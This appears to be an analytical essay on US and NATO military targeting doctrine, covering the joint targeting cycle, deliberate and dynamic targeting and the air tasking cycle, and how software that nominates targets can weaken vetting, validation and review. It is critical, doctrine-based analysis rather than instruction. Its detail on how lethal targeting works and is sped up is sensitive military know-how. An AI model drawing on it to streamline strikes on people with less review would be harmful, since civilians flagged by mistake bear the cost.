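# Deliberate and dynamic military targeting when algorithms nominate the targets

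## How deliberate and dynamic targeting work

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces select what to attack, rank the candidates, and match a weapon or some other means to each one. US doctrine defines a target as any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for action. Targets can be buildings, vehicles, individual people, organisations or parts of computer networks. In what US forces call deliberate targeting, staffs develop, review, list and schedule a target before the current execution period, usually days ahead. Dynamic targeting is a compressed process for targets that staffs find or select too late for the current plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* gives a detailed public account of both. Under its 2018 edition, US commanders are to follow the publication unless they judge that exceptional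 circumstances dictate otherwise.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting both start with a nomination, a proposal to consider a specific person, place or object for attack. Analysts have traditionally written nominations, but decision-support systems can produce them much faster. These systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Their speed raises the concern that deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, will become permanently as rushed as dynamic targeting and lose its safeguards.

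### A depot and a launcher

Suppose an enemy army gets its fuel from a depot at the edge of a town and moves its ballistic missiles around the countryside on truck-mounted launchers.

Analysts have known about the depot for years. One of them opens a target folder, the file that holds the evidence, location, function and restrictions for a single target, and colleagues add imagery, precise coordinates for the storage tanks and a list of the units the depot supplies. A board of staff officers confirms that a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives, and the depot goes on the joint target list. Weeks later, four days before an offensive, the army's planners ask for its destruction. Specialists pick a weapon that should rupture the tanks without reaching the nearest houses, and the commander approves the list for that day. The air tasking order, the daily order that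 assigns aircraft and weapons to targets, gives the job to a squadron and sets the time. The crew bombs the tanks. The next morning, analysts check new imagery to see whether the depot is still pumping.

Planners cannot write the launcher into such an order because they do not know where it will be on the day. At two in the afternoon, a drone crew sees a long vehicle pull out of a wood. Before it reaches cover again, staff in the operations centre have to establish that it is a launcher and not a tanker lorry, keep a sensor on it, look for civilians on the road, confirm that they are allowed to attack it, and find an aircraft with a suitable weapon and a clear path. They divert a jet that took off that morning with a different task. The jet strikes, and the drone's camera shows a burning vehicle.

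The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cautions against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since the deliberate planning cycle is flexible enough to include most mobile targets. Fixed targets can also be dynamic. If a source reports at noon that a missile convoy is refuelling at a depot and will leave by evening, the depot becomes a dynamic target for that afternoon. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, timing is the primary factor that decides between the two categories, and neither indicates the kind of target involved. They divide deliberate targets into scheduled and on-call, and dynamic targets into unscheduled and unanticipated. On this account, deliberate and dynamic targets get the same treatment at different speeds, though whether that is true depends on the details.

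### The joint targeting cycle

The common framework for both routes is a cycle of six phases, which staffs may overlap or repeat.

Phase 1 covers the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. Within the strategic guidance of the President and the Secretary of Defense, the joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, sets objectives and priorities, states which actions against targets are authorised, and decides who may validate targets on the commander's behalf. The commander also sets the criteria for time-sensitive targets, which are approved in advance for immediate attack because they are dangerous or fleeting. The staff writes the measures for judging success later. Much of this happens before any fighting. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, advises planners in its student guide to do some deliberate targeting, at least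 notionally, well before an operation begins, because they cannot otherwise estimate what forces it will need.

Most of the slow work happens in Phase 2, target development and prioritisation. The command's intelligence directorate and its counterparts in the air, land and maritime components first analyse enemy systems, then the objects within them. The depot is part of the enemy's fuel supply system, which also includes wells, refineries, pipelines and other storage. Analysts rate each part for criticality, which includes how soon its loss would affect the enemy's fighting units and how quickly the enemy could repair it, and for vulnerability, which includes spare capacity and reserves elsewhere. If the enemy has two months of fuel in other tanks, analysts have good reason to leave the depot alone.

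Next they develop each target in basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each of which requires a minimum set of data. A target that completes the intermediate stage goes on a list of candidates. It is vetted if the commander has asked for that, and then validated. It then joins the joint target list, or the restricted target list if conditions apply to any attack on it. The components propose targets from those lists for a particular period, the air component normally merges the proposals into one draft in order of priority, and the joint force commander approves it. The draft may hold more targets than the available forces can attack, so planners draw a cut line, and targets below it will probably wait.

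US staffs therefore use the word "nomination" both when someone proposes an entity for development and when a component puts forward a finished, validated target for a given day. A detection by software corresponds to the first kind of nomination, which opens a folder and is far from a proposal to strike. Much confusion about machines "generating targets" comes from treating the two kinds as the same.

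In phase 3, capabilities analysis, weaponeers work out which weapon, and how much of it, would create the desired effect on each critical part of the target. They also consider non-lethal means, and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. Phase 4 covers the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. Component planners compare the target folders and estimates with the status of aircraft, crews and munitions, then brief the commander, who approves, rejects or changes the target list. The planners then issue the air tasking order and its equivalents for other forces.

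Phase 5 is mission planning and execution. The units that will carry out the strike do the detailed planning, and the staff checks that each planned target still contributes to the objectives and is still at the location recorded in its folder. Dynamic targeting takes place during this phase. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts and operators judge the physical and functional damage, the performance of the munitions and any collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again.

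### The air tasking cycle

An air tasking order normally covers 24 hours of flying, but the U.S. Air Force put the time needed to prepare one at 72 to 96 hours. Because aircraft must fly every day, staff have to start a new order each day before earlier ones are finished, so a headquarters works on several at once.

Strategists settle the objectives and guidance for Friday's order on Tuesday. On Wednesday targeting staff and planners develop its targets and match weapons to them. On Thursday a production team writes the order and sends it out, and on Friday crews fly it. So on Friday the headquarters is working on five orders: it is assessing Thursday's, flying Friday's, producing Saturday's, planning Sunday's in detail and setting the strategy for Monday's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat five as the minimum, because assessment of older orders may still be running.

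The Air Force attributes the 72-hour length of the cycle to time and distance, the notice that crews and aircraft need, and the work of fitting in the other components' requirements. Intelligence adds to the load, since targeting and assessment together account for most of the collection that a joint force requires of its sensors and analysts. On this account, the time lawyers and analysts have for review is a by-product of logistics. If aircraft become easier to re-task, or drones replace them over short distances, that time may disappear without anyone having decided to cut the review.

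The 72 to 96 hours also cover only the scheduling of a target. Staff may have developed the depot as a target in peacetime, months before any order mentioned it. The Joint Chiefs distinguish the air tasking cycle, which has fixed time horizons, from the joint targeting cycle, which has flexible ones and includes work that staffs do before and after conflicts. A target can therefore be well researched even when the planning cycle is short, provided someone did the research earlier. Once the order is out, the staff who run the current day's flying handle any change of target through dynamic targeting.

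### The six dynamic steps

The dynamic steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The launcher passes through all of them in an afternoon.

**Find.** The drone crew detects something that meets enough criteria to be worth evaluating, which doctrine calls an emerging target. Staff can then match it to a planned target and confirm or change the planned action, pursue it immediately, pass it to deliberate targeting if it can wait, keep watching if they do not yet know what it is, or discard it and, if necessary, add it to the no-strike list.

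**Fix.** Analysts turn more sensors on the vehicle to obtain positive identification based on observed characteristics such as its shape or electronic emissions. They refine its location to the accuracy a weapon needs and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.

**Track.** A sensor follows the launcher until the strike has had its effect. If the sensor loses the launcher under trees, the staff must repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step.

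**Target.** In this decision step, operations personnel validate the target, satisfy restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, clear the airspace and the ground around the aim point, and obtain approval.

**Engage.** The operations centre sends the order to the aircraft and confirms that the crew has received and understood it. Identification continues through the attack in case the situation changes.

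**Assess.** Staff make a first estimate of the damage. They may order another attack after a confirmed miss, but otherwise wait for the fuller assessment in phase 6.

Finding, fixing and tracking mostly take sensor time, while the "target" and "engage" steps take people and decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the "target" step can be slow because it must satisfy so many requirements. Software that detects launchers speeds up the find step and sends more work to the "target" step, which already took staff the longest. Staff can run steps in parallel, and one armed aircraft with good sensors can carry out the whole sequence with much less coordination and a shorter approval. Outsiders can verify little beyond this outline, because the detailed procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution.

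Much of the launcher strike was prepared beforehand, though it looks improvised. A command that faces ballistic missiles would already keep folders on them. The commander would have named launchers as time-sensitive targets and stated how much risk to accept, and the components would have rehearsed their roles. The Joint Chiefs hold that the key to such strikes is to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance, and that all targets except unanticipated ones should flow from deliberate targeting. Because fast strikes depend on this slower work in earlier months, a force that gave up deliberate targeting would in time get worse at dynamic targeting too.

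### What the safeguards should catch

Eight checks in deliberate targeting matter for the rest of the argument. The table lists each one with the error it is meant to prevent and its counterpart, if any, in the "target" step of dynamic targeting.

| Safeguard | Error it should catch | Counterpart in the "target" step |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | A misread function, or a target whose loss would not trouble the enemy | Staff define the desired effect, measure coordinates and finalise the target data |
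| Vetting | Mistaken intelligence, above all about objects with civilian as well as military uses | None; staff take up entities as already vetted |
| Validation | A strike outside the commander's guidance, the law of war or the rules of engagement | The opening action of the step |
| Coordination board | Conflicts between the components' plans, and priorities that have drifted from the commander's intent | No board; operations staff coordinate and obtain approval |
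| No-strike and restricted lists | Attacks on protected objects, or attacks that would hurt friendly operations | Both lists are inputs to the step |
| Collateral damage estimate | Civilian harm that is excessive, or beyond what this commander may approve | A required output of the step |
| Legal review | An unlawful choice of target or means that other staff have missed | A legal check within validation; no separate sign-off among the outputs |
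| Assessment after the strike | Misses, wrong predictions and unintended damage | A request for sensors to observe the result; assessment follows as its own step |

Six of the eight elements of deliberate targeting have a recognisable counterpart in dynamic targeting, which supports the claim that the two routes differ mainly in timing. The exceptions are vetting and the coordination board.

Vetting checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, using the expertise of the national intelligence agencies. In the 2018 doctrine it is optional even for deliberate targeting. The joint force commander starts it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and leave less attention for the risky cases. An adverse result does not bind the commander. In dynamic targeting,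 the "target" step begins with operations personnel validating "all vetted entities". This is reasonable for a launcher type that the agencies studied last year, but for an object first detected that day, the only comparable test is the positive identification in the fix step. Positive identification can establish that a vehicle is a lorry of a certain model, but it is harder to establish what the lorry is doing for the enemy. The U.S. Air Force concedes that analysts often cannot observe a target's function directly and must infer it.

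The joint targeting coordination board brings together the joint staff and all the components, usually under the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander. It works on future operations, with a notional agenda that runs from a review of the past 24 hours to the commander's guidance for the next 72. Changes on the day of execution normally go to the operations directorate instead. Dynamic targets therefore bypass the board by design, along with the people whose job is to ask whether a strike still serves the plan. According to the Air Force, when nobody asks this question, staff absorbed in the daily routine fall into "blind target servicing", hitting what appears without reference to strategy. The commander's standing guidance takes the board's place, and its usefulness depends on how well the commander anticipated the situation.

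The remaining checks are still made, but in less time. The no-strike list names objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools and the embassies of neutral states. The Joint Chiefs stress that it is not a target list. The restricted list holds valid targets with conditions on any attack, and the Joint Chiefs give the example of a mobile-phone mast that friendly forces also rely on. Consulting a list is quick, so rushing does little harm to these two checks if the lists are right.

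In deliberate targeting, planners estimate the collateral damage for each weapon they might use against each target, and doctrine forbids them to decide on a strike by a numerical process alone. Cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Dynamic targets, such as a launcher, also get an estimate, but the Joint Chiefs allow a commander in a major campaign to accept a higher risk to civilians in order to strike weapons of mass destruction sooner. Deliberate and dynamic targeting can therefore differ in how much risk to civilians is acceptable, as well as in the time available to decide.

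In deliberate targeting, the command's lawyer reviews both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces. When decisions must be made quickly, doctrine requires that a lawyer be immediately available and advises staff at every level of command to consult one.

The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence and rigour to target development on both routes, but they concede that staff might not characterise a dynamic target in as much detail before the strike. They also define a fully developed target slightly differently when time is short. In the full cycle, analysts must have finished all three stages and hold enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. On compressed timelines, they need only enough intelligence. An auditor can check whether the stages were finished, but whether the intelligence was enough is a judgement made by the people who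 want to strike the target before it moves.

All of this is doctrine, which sets out what staffs should do. It is poor evidence of what a particular headquarters does when things go badly, in either deliberate or dynamic targeting.

### The strong and weak forms of the erosion claim

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs urged commanders to automate the steps of deliberate and dynamic targeting where possible, while keeping up due diligence in analysis. They considered a fast flow of information even more critical for fleeting targets. In the same appendix they warned that processes with rapidly changing or perishable data are poorly suited to automation, because users may act on expired information without knowing its limits. A launcher's position can expire very quickly, so the same target gives reasons both to automate and to be cautious. The software they had in mind stored target folders, calculated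 weapon effects and passed lists between headquarters. The risk is more serious when software also proposes the targets.

The strong form of the claim is that all targeting becomes dynamic. Nominations arrive so quickly that staff see no point in holding them for a later air tasking order, so they pass each one to the people running the current day's operations, who send whatever aircraft are already airborne. The air tasking order becomes just a pool of aircraft waiting for instructions, the coordination board has nothing to coordinate, and standing guidance replaces the first four phases of the targeting cycle.

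Software can remove the delay in deliberate targeting if it comes from finding and documenting targets, but if it comes from readying crews, tankers and munitions and reconciling the plans of several services, faster nomination only adds targets below the cut line. The Air Force's explanation of the 72 to 96 hours suggests that preparation and coordination cause the delay, at least in large air campaigns over long distances. Planners also gain nothing by rushing a strike on a fixed target such as a depot. The strong form of the claim is much more plausible for a force that fights close to home with armed drones constantly overhead.

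The weak form of the claim is that targets keep the same labels while people do less of the work behind them. The depot still has a folder, a validation, a place on the joint target list and a slot in Friday's order. But software filled the folder from a template, the board reviewed it for a few seconds among hundreds of others, and nobody asked for vetting, which was optional. Doctrine offers little protection against this because it defines the categories by timing. A target that staff schedule before the current execution period counts as deliberate, however little its folder contains.

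The weak form is more likely and harder to detect, because the records of a superficially reviewed deliberate strike can look like those of a thoroughly reviewed one unless someone examines how long the reviewers took, what they changed and how often they refused. Software could also make dynamic targeting more thorough. If it keeps a current folder on every known launcher type, checks a moving vehicle's surroundings against the no-strike list and drafts a collateral estimate while the drone is still tracking the vehicle, the afternoon strike could receive checks that used to take a week. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the time that automation saves to review targets more carefully or to strike more of them.

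## Classifying a target that an algorithm has nominated

When software nominates a target, headquarters has to decide what type of target it is, because the type affects who reviews and approves a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise four types, two for deliberate targeting and two for dynamic targeting. Their definitions suit targets that analysts find one at a time, but software can produce targets that fit two definitions at once, or that change type overnight although nobody has learned anything new about them.

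### The four types

The 2018 doctrine groups the two deliberate types (scheduled and on-call) as planned targets and the two dynamic types (unscheduled and unanticipated) as targets of opportunity.

- Scheduled targets are those that forces will attack at a specific time, such as the depot in Friday's order.
- On-call targets have an attack planned but no time set. The commander expects to locate them soon enough to carry out the plan. A missile unit that the command has studied, with aircraft standing by for its launchers, is an example.
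- Unscheduled targets are on the joint target list or the restricted target list but not in the current plan. Nobody proposed them for this period, or they did not make the commander's prioritised list, or the staff did not expect to be able to reach them.
- Unanticipated targets are on neither list, because the staff did not know about them or did not expect them to be there.

Only scheduled targets normally go through the deliberate process from start to finish, and only unanticipated targets go entirely through the dynamic one. On-call and unscheduled targets go through parts of both. Staff plan an attack on an on-call target deliberately and usually carry it out dynamically. An unscheduled target reached its list through deliberate targeting, but the people running the current day's operations decide to strike it. A "dynamic strike" can therefore hit a target with a five-year-old folder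 or one that a sensor picked up an hour ago.

"Time-sensitive" is a separate designation that can apply to targets on either route. Only the joint force commander can confer it.

These definitions may not be the latest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated March 2025, shows the targeting publication as current but gives no edition date, and readers need a military identity card to open the publication. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) also cites it without a date. The school still teaches the six-phase cycle and gives dynamic targeting its own one-hour lesson, so the framework has survived, but a newer restricted edition could have changed the wording of the four types.

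### The 2007 change of terms

Until 2007, US doctrine called the two categories "planned" and "immediate" targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) renamed them "deliberate" and "dynamic". It kept "planned" as a description of targets and paired it with "targets of opportunity". Having separate terms for processes and targets made it easier to say that staff had planned a target and then struck it through dynamic targeting.

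The 2007 edition called targets that were listed but not selected "unplanned". By 2018 the Joint Chiefs were calling them "unscheduled", which is more accurate because such a target may already be validated and have a full folder, and lack only a place in the current order.

Under the 2007 definition, a target may end up in the dynamic process because staff identified it too late or did not select it in time. Better detection software should reduce late identifications. It does not help with selection, which depends on priorities, aircraft and people's attention, and it may make selection harder by adding targets to choose from. A force with excellent detection could therefore carry out more dynamic strikes than before, mostly on targets it had known about for days.

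### NATO's wording

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines scheduled and on-call targets almost exactly as the Joint Chiefs do. It describes dynamic targets differently, as validated, listed targets that planners did not select, targets still in development, or unanticipated targets.

The 2018 US definitions have no obvious place for a target that is still in development. It is not "unscheduled", because unscheduled targets are on the joint target list and it is not, and "unanticipated" is a poor description of something analysts have been working on for a week. The gap mattered little when a command had a few dozen half-finished target folders, but it matters more when software can open thousands.

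NATO also describes dynamic targets as ones that threaten the force or the mission because operations have changed. The Joint Chiefs require only that the target meet the criteria for achieving the commander's objectives. NATO's wording is stricter, although the same paragraph also includes unexpected targets that meet operational criteria, without mentioning a threat.

NATO adds a third category, combat engagement, for action against an adversary, outside self-defence, when events move too fast for deliberate or dynamic targeting. A company that meets an enemy patrol on a road would fit. The urgency has to come from the engagement, so the category should not cover a strike that is urgent only because a queue of machine nominations is about to go out of date.

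The United States recorded ten reservations to the NATO text. None specifically addresses the deliberate and dynamic categories, but one directs US personnel to follow US joint doctrine wherever it differs from the NATO text. Allied and US officers in the same headquarters could therefore label the same partly developed target differently.

### Three tests

The two doctrines support three tests for classifying a target.

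The timing test depends on when staff identified the target relative to the period in which they would strike it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat timing as the main factor and tie the deliberate and dynamic categories to the planning phase in which staff identify and attack the target.

The list test is whether the target is on the joint target list or the restricted target list. In US doctrine, this separates unscheduled targets, which are on one of the lists, from unanticipated targets, which are on neither.

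The development test is based on how much of the basic, intermediate and advanced target development analysts have finished. For the basic stage, NATO requires a target's identification, location, function, significance and description. NATO also says that dynamic targets have normally had some development, though not always enough.

When people do all the work, the three tests usually agree. Suppose that analysts need three days to develop a target and that it then waits two days for a validation board. A target found on Monday cannot be on the list before Saturday. More generally, if development takes a time D and the wait for validation takes V, a target found at time t can enter an order that closes at time C only if

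t ≤ C − (D + V).

As long as D + V is several days, a target's presence in the order is good evidence that the staff have known about it for at least that long and that somebody has studied it. An auditor can therefore infer from the order roughly how old a target is and how much work went into it.

Software can cut D to minutes by filling in the folder's fields. A rule that approves entries automatically cuts V to almost nothing. The condition then becomes t ≤ C, so a target found just before the order closes can still be included. A target's presence in the order no longer shows how long anyone has known about it or whether anyone looked at it.

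The tests can also give different results in a way that favours more careful strikes. If a drone spots a vehicle and, ten minutes later, software matches it to an existing record of the unit, its equipment and its usual hiding places, the target is new by the timing test but well developed by the development test. Staff could know more about it than about many scheduled targets.

Israeli forces use systems that "bank" targets, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI. Such a bank satisfies the list test only if someone validated each entry. Otherwise it is closer to the candidate target list, whose entries still await validation.

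### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five nominations. An order "closes" when planners stop accepting targets for it.

| Nomination | When identified | On a list? | Developed? | Type under the 2018 doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old depot that a model moves up the ranking | Years ago | Yes | Yes, though the folder may be out of date | Scheduled if it makes the next order, unscheduled if staff strike it today |
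| A launcher of a type approved in advance | Type known, vehicle just located | The command has designated the type | Type studied, this vehicle not | On-call if staff planned an attack on it |
| A known building flagged for new activity | Building long ago, activity today | No | Location only | Unanticipated if urgent, otherwise a candidate for development |
| A person scored by a classifier | Today | No | Hardly | Not yet a target; unanticipated if staff confirm and strike now |
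| The same person, listed automatically six hours before the next order closes | Today | In the database, yes | Fields filled in, nobody checked | Scheduled by timing, but without the validation that the list requires |

The depot is the easiest to classify, because the model has only proposed a different priority for a known target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list a change in priority among the things that can make an unscheduled target worth striking in the current period. The risk is that the old validation no longer holds. If considerable time has passed since validation, the Joint Chiefs want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides. NATO's definition of validation refers to continued compliance with the commander's objectives and the law, so an approval from three years ago is not enough on its own. Staff should also ask what moved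 the depot up, because new imagery of tanker lorries is a reason to strike it, while a programmer's change to the weights in the ranking formula is a reason to check the formula.

The launcher is on-call if the command knew that the enemy had such launchers, planned how to attack them and expected to find them in time. It would usually be time-sensitive as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe time-sensitive targets as normally "known but not located" and give a mobile ballistic missile as their example. Detection software changes little about this classification because it performs the find step. If nobody expected launchers in that country, the same vehicle would be unanticipated.

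A building is harder to classify, because "known" can refer to the building or to its function. Suppose a warehouse has been on military maps for ten years as a furniture store, and a model detects lorries arriving at night in a pattern that it associates with ammunition. The staff have known about the building for a decade but have suspected its military function for only an hour. The warehouse's function for the adversary is what makes it a target, so staff should count from when they first suspected that function. NATO similarly divides positive identification into function and location. Here the map record gives the location, but the model only guesses at the function, so a folder that combines the two can look more complete than it is. Unless the lorries are about to leave with something dangerous, staff have no reason to strike the warehouse that night and can pass it to deliberate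 targeting.

Suppose a classifier trained on phone records gives a man a high score for membership of an armed group, and he is not on any target list. At most he is what US doctrine calls an emerging target. The score may justify evaluating him, but it cannot replace the evaluation. If staff confirmed his role and the command struck him the same day, he would be an unanticipated target. Even if the data went back months, the command had only been collecting his phone records along with everyone else's. Nobody had identified him as a possible target, so the command had not been tracking him.

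Now suppose that the software adds him to the joint target list at noon, and the order for the day after tomorrow closes at six. Planners assign an aircraft and a time for the strike. By the timing test he is a scheduled target and the strike is deliberate, although the evidence against him has not changed since that morning.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff offer a reply in their statement that deliberate targeting results in "properly vetted and validated" targets on the proper list. The better reading is that only validated targets belong on that list, so the man is not on it, whatever the database shows, and at most belongs on the candidate list. But the sentence could also describe what deliberate targeting usually produces, rather than set a condition that a strike must meet to count as deliberate. A headquarters that had automated its lists would have an obvious interest in this looser reading,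 and would probably add that a commander had approved the rule by which the software made the entry.

### Approving criteria as a form of planning

That last defence leads to the broader claim that a commander who approves a model's criteria in advance has thereby planned every target the model later finds.

Some of the doctrine supports deciding early, since commanders already approve classes of targets before anyone has located a member of the class. The 2007 edition described a time-sensitive target as a target or "target type" that the commander had designated, and the 2018 edition refers to a target or a set of targets. The commander's guidance in the first phase of the cycle includes criteria for acquiring and identifying targets. NATO requires its governing council to approve broad target sets, and commanders can adopt target selection standards, which specify, for example, how accurate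 and how recent a detection must be. Deciding early also gives staff time to debate the decision and lawyers time to review it.

On-call targets are the best precedent for targets that an algorithm nominates, since neither has a time or place attached when staff plan the attack. But staff who plan for on-call launchers know that the launchers exist, probably have an estimate of how many there are, have chosen a suitable weapon and expect to find them. The commander who approves a classifier's criteria knows none of this about the people it will flag. The commander is approving a method of finding targets, and the number and identity of the targets depend on what the method finds.

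A more serious difficulty is that meeting criteria the commander set beforehand is what qualifies a target for the *dynamic* process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define targets of opportunity as targets that meet the criteria for achieving the commander's objectives but that planners did not select in the current cycle. NATO describes unexpected targets in nearly the same way and adds that staff need resources to finish developing, validating and prioritising them. If meeting the criteria were enough to make a target planned, almost no targets would be unanticipated, because every lawful strike has to meet the commander's criteria in some form.

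The criteria also differ in how reliably they identify the right targets. A ballistic missile launcher has no civilian use, so a crew that has confirmed what the vehicle is also knows its function. A classifier's criteria are indirect. Suppose that 5,000 of the 500,000 adults in an area are fighters, and that a classifier flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 fighters and 4,950 other people, so more than half will have been flagged by mistake. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the people sought are rare. A commander who approved this model would have approved criteria that most of the flagged people met only by error, so it would be strange to say that the commander had planned to attack them.

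Launcher detectors also make mistakes, for example when a tanker lorry looks like a launcher. A drone crew can usually tell the two apart by looking more closely, but a closer look at a man on a street does not show whether he belongs to an armed group.

The criteria may also change after the commander approves them. If technicians lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 or retrain the model on new data, it flags more people or different people, but the commander approved only the old version. A software update does not change what counts as a launcher, although it might change the detector's errors.

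Asking what decision staff are confirming on the day of the strike helps to classify a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that, for planned targets, the dynamic steps simply confirm, verify and validate decisions that staff have already made. For an on-call launcher, staff have already decided what to attack, why and with what. For the man whom the classifier flagged, they have decided only that members of the group may be attacked, so someone still has to decide whether he is a member.

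A limited form of the claim is true. A commander could approve a narrow class of targets with features that a crew can observe, along with an estimate of how many exist, a planned weapon, a limit on civilian harm and a requirement that a person confirm each identification. Staff would then almost have a plan for on-call targets, and software that found them would only be doing what a good sensor does. Approving a score threshold settles much less than this and is better understood as giving guidance, which staff need to handle any unanticipated target.

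### What turns on the label

The doctrine is clear on several points. A detection that is not on any target list is not a planned target, however high its score. An entry needs validation before it belongs on the joint target list. Designating a type of target as time-sensitive does not remove the need to identify the individual vehicle.

The 2018 text sets no minimum interval between listing a target and striking it. It lets the joint force commander delegate validation but does not address whether the delegate could be a software rule. Its references to boards and staffs suggest not. It also does not define when staff have "identified" a target. For the man with the phone, that could be when the network recorded his calls in March, when the classifier scored him last night, or when an analyst accepted the score, which may not have happened. The last is the most defensible starting point,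 because before then nobody in the command had reached a view about him.

First, the label affects how a target is approved. The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves scheduled targets as part of a prioritised list. Dynamic strikes also need approval, in line with the commander's guidance. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct link to the crew. NATO calls this power target engagement authority and lets commanders delegate it, depending on the type of target and the risk of collateral damage. A more senior person may therefore approve a scheduled target, but as one of many on a list, while a more junior person may approve a dynamic target after looking only at that target, with live video. If the man in the example is going to be attacked, it is not obvious that he is safer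 as a scheduled target than as a dynamic one.

Targets that exceed set limits for collateral damage or political sensitivity should go to higher authority whether they are classified as deliberate or dynamic.

A target's review depends heavily on whether it is labeled deliberate or dynamic, because dynamic targets bypass the coordination board. When software nominates a target late in planning, staff can lose the benefit of both routes. The target enters the deliberate process after most of the discussion has finished. Current operations staff, who should scrutinize an unfamiliar target, will then see it as already planned and may only check that it is still there.

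A command that records each strike only as "deliberate" or "dynamic" will count the strike on the man as deliberate, and its figures could show planned targeting increasing in the same month that analysts stopped reading the folders. With little extra work, staff can record separately when a sensor or model first flagged the target, when a named person accepted the identification, who validated it and when, and which stages of development people had checked. An auditor can then apply all three tests without relying on the label.

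## Deciding whether a target needs the fast process

Staff who have classified a target still have to decide how quickly to act on it. It is more useful to compare how long the target will stay vulnerable with how long a full review would take than to ask whether it missed the current air tasking order. A warehouse that a model flagged an hour ago may have missed the order, but it will still be standing next week. Staff who follow U.S. Air Force doctrine already make half of this comparison in the fix step, where they estimate the target's "window of vulnerability" to determine how fast they must act.

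### A 20-minute window and a six-hour review

Suppose a headquarters needs six hours for a full review, including vetting, validation, a collateral damage estimate and legal advice. Call the review time R. Let W be the length of the window, a the time that passes before a sensor detects the target, and S the time an aircraft needs to reach it and release a weapon. The full review fits only if

a + R + S ≤ W.

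Suppose a missile launcher stays in the open for 20 minutes. If a drone crew detects it after four minutes and the nearest jet is eight minutes away, staff have eight minutes in total for all their decisions. A six-hour review takes 18 times as long as the launcher is exposed, so it could not finish in time even with instant detection and an aircraft directly overhead.

A fuel depot that will stand for another three months can be struck at any point in about 2,160 hours, and a six-hour review uses less than 0.3% of that time. A commander who skips the review destroys the depot six hours sooner, which denies the enemy an extra quarter of a day's fuel.

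Occasionally that fuel matters. The window tells staff whether the target will still be there after the review, but not what it will do in the meantime. A launcher may fire at a city while they deliberate, and a depot may be supplying an attack that starts at dawn. A fuller comparison sets the cost of waiting against the mistakes that a review would prevent. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > q × V + C,

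where p is the probability that the review would stop a mistaken strike, H the harm that such a strike would do, q the probability that the target escapes during the review, V the value of hitting it, and C the damage it does while staff wait.

No commander has these numbers, but the formula helps explain why a short window alone does not justify the fast process. For a mobile launcher with its missile visibly raised, q is close to one and p is close to zero, so waiting makes little sense. If a classifier has flagged a man from phone records and he is about to drive away, q is also close to one, but p could easily be a half, so the case for striking him at once is much weaker. There may also be another chance to strike, since a launcher that goes back under cover will probably come out again.

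Staff can prepare most of a launcher strike in advance, but they have to wait until the launcher appears to identify the particular vehicle and check who is near it. If those two tasks take less than eight minutes, the launcher gets nearly a full review within its window. If nobody expected the target, staff have only those eight minutes to review it.

### Earlier detection and wider sensing

Detection software can leave more time for decisions by shortening the time needed to notice a target. With a 20-minute window and an eight-minute jet flight, a drone crew that took 12 minutes to notice a launcher would leave no time for decisions. Software that detected the launcher in two minutes would leave ten.

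Software may also lengthen the window. The U.S. Air Force describes running the dynamic steps partly in reverse. Once staff know that a vehicle is a valid target, they search recorded sensor data to trace it back to its point of origin, such as a base camp. This proved especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. Searching old footage is tedious for people but well suited to software, and it could lead staff from a launcher that appears for 20 minutes to a hiding place they can study for days.

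Wider sensing has the opposite effect. Suppose an enemy has 40 launchers and each comes out twice a day. Sensors that cover a twentieth of the area will detect about four appearances a day, and sensors that cover half of it will detect 40. The enemy still has 40 launchers, but the staff face ten times as many decisions that they must make within minutes.

RUSI illustrates the scale with a British force facing a Russian combined arms army. Headquarters and their fall-back sites alone would add 40 to 45 potential targets, and one such army recently included 170 drone crews. Equipment that detects radio and radar signals could reveal hundreds of possible targets before anyone examined phone data. Some of the signals would be decoys, so staff would need other sensors, which would be in short supply, to confirm what they had found. Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors and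 weapons across the forces, aims to multiply dynamic strikes.

A force that acquires software for both earlier detection and wider sensing will probably spend more of its time on urgent decisions. Earlier detection gives the force a few more minutes to decide each case, but wider sensing can multiply the number of cases.

Neither effect makes a fixed building urgent, although what is inside it can leave. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a building under observation that becomes a target only when a critical person, group or piece of equipment arrives. The time available to strike then depends on how long they stay, but staff can finish assessing the building and its neighbours and choosing a weapon beforehand.

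### The criteria for time-sensitive targets

US doctrine classes targets that justify disrupting other plans as time-sensitive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the joint force commander give a target this status if it poses, or will soon pose, a direct danger to friendly forces or noncombatants, or if it is a highly lucrative and fleeting opportunity. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Joint Time-Sensitive Targeting* quotes an older definition that gives the same grounds but mentions danger only to friendly forces.

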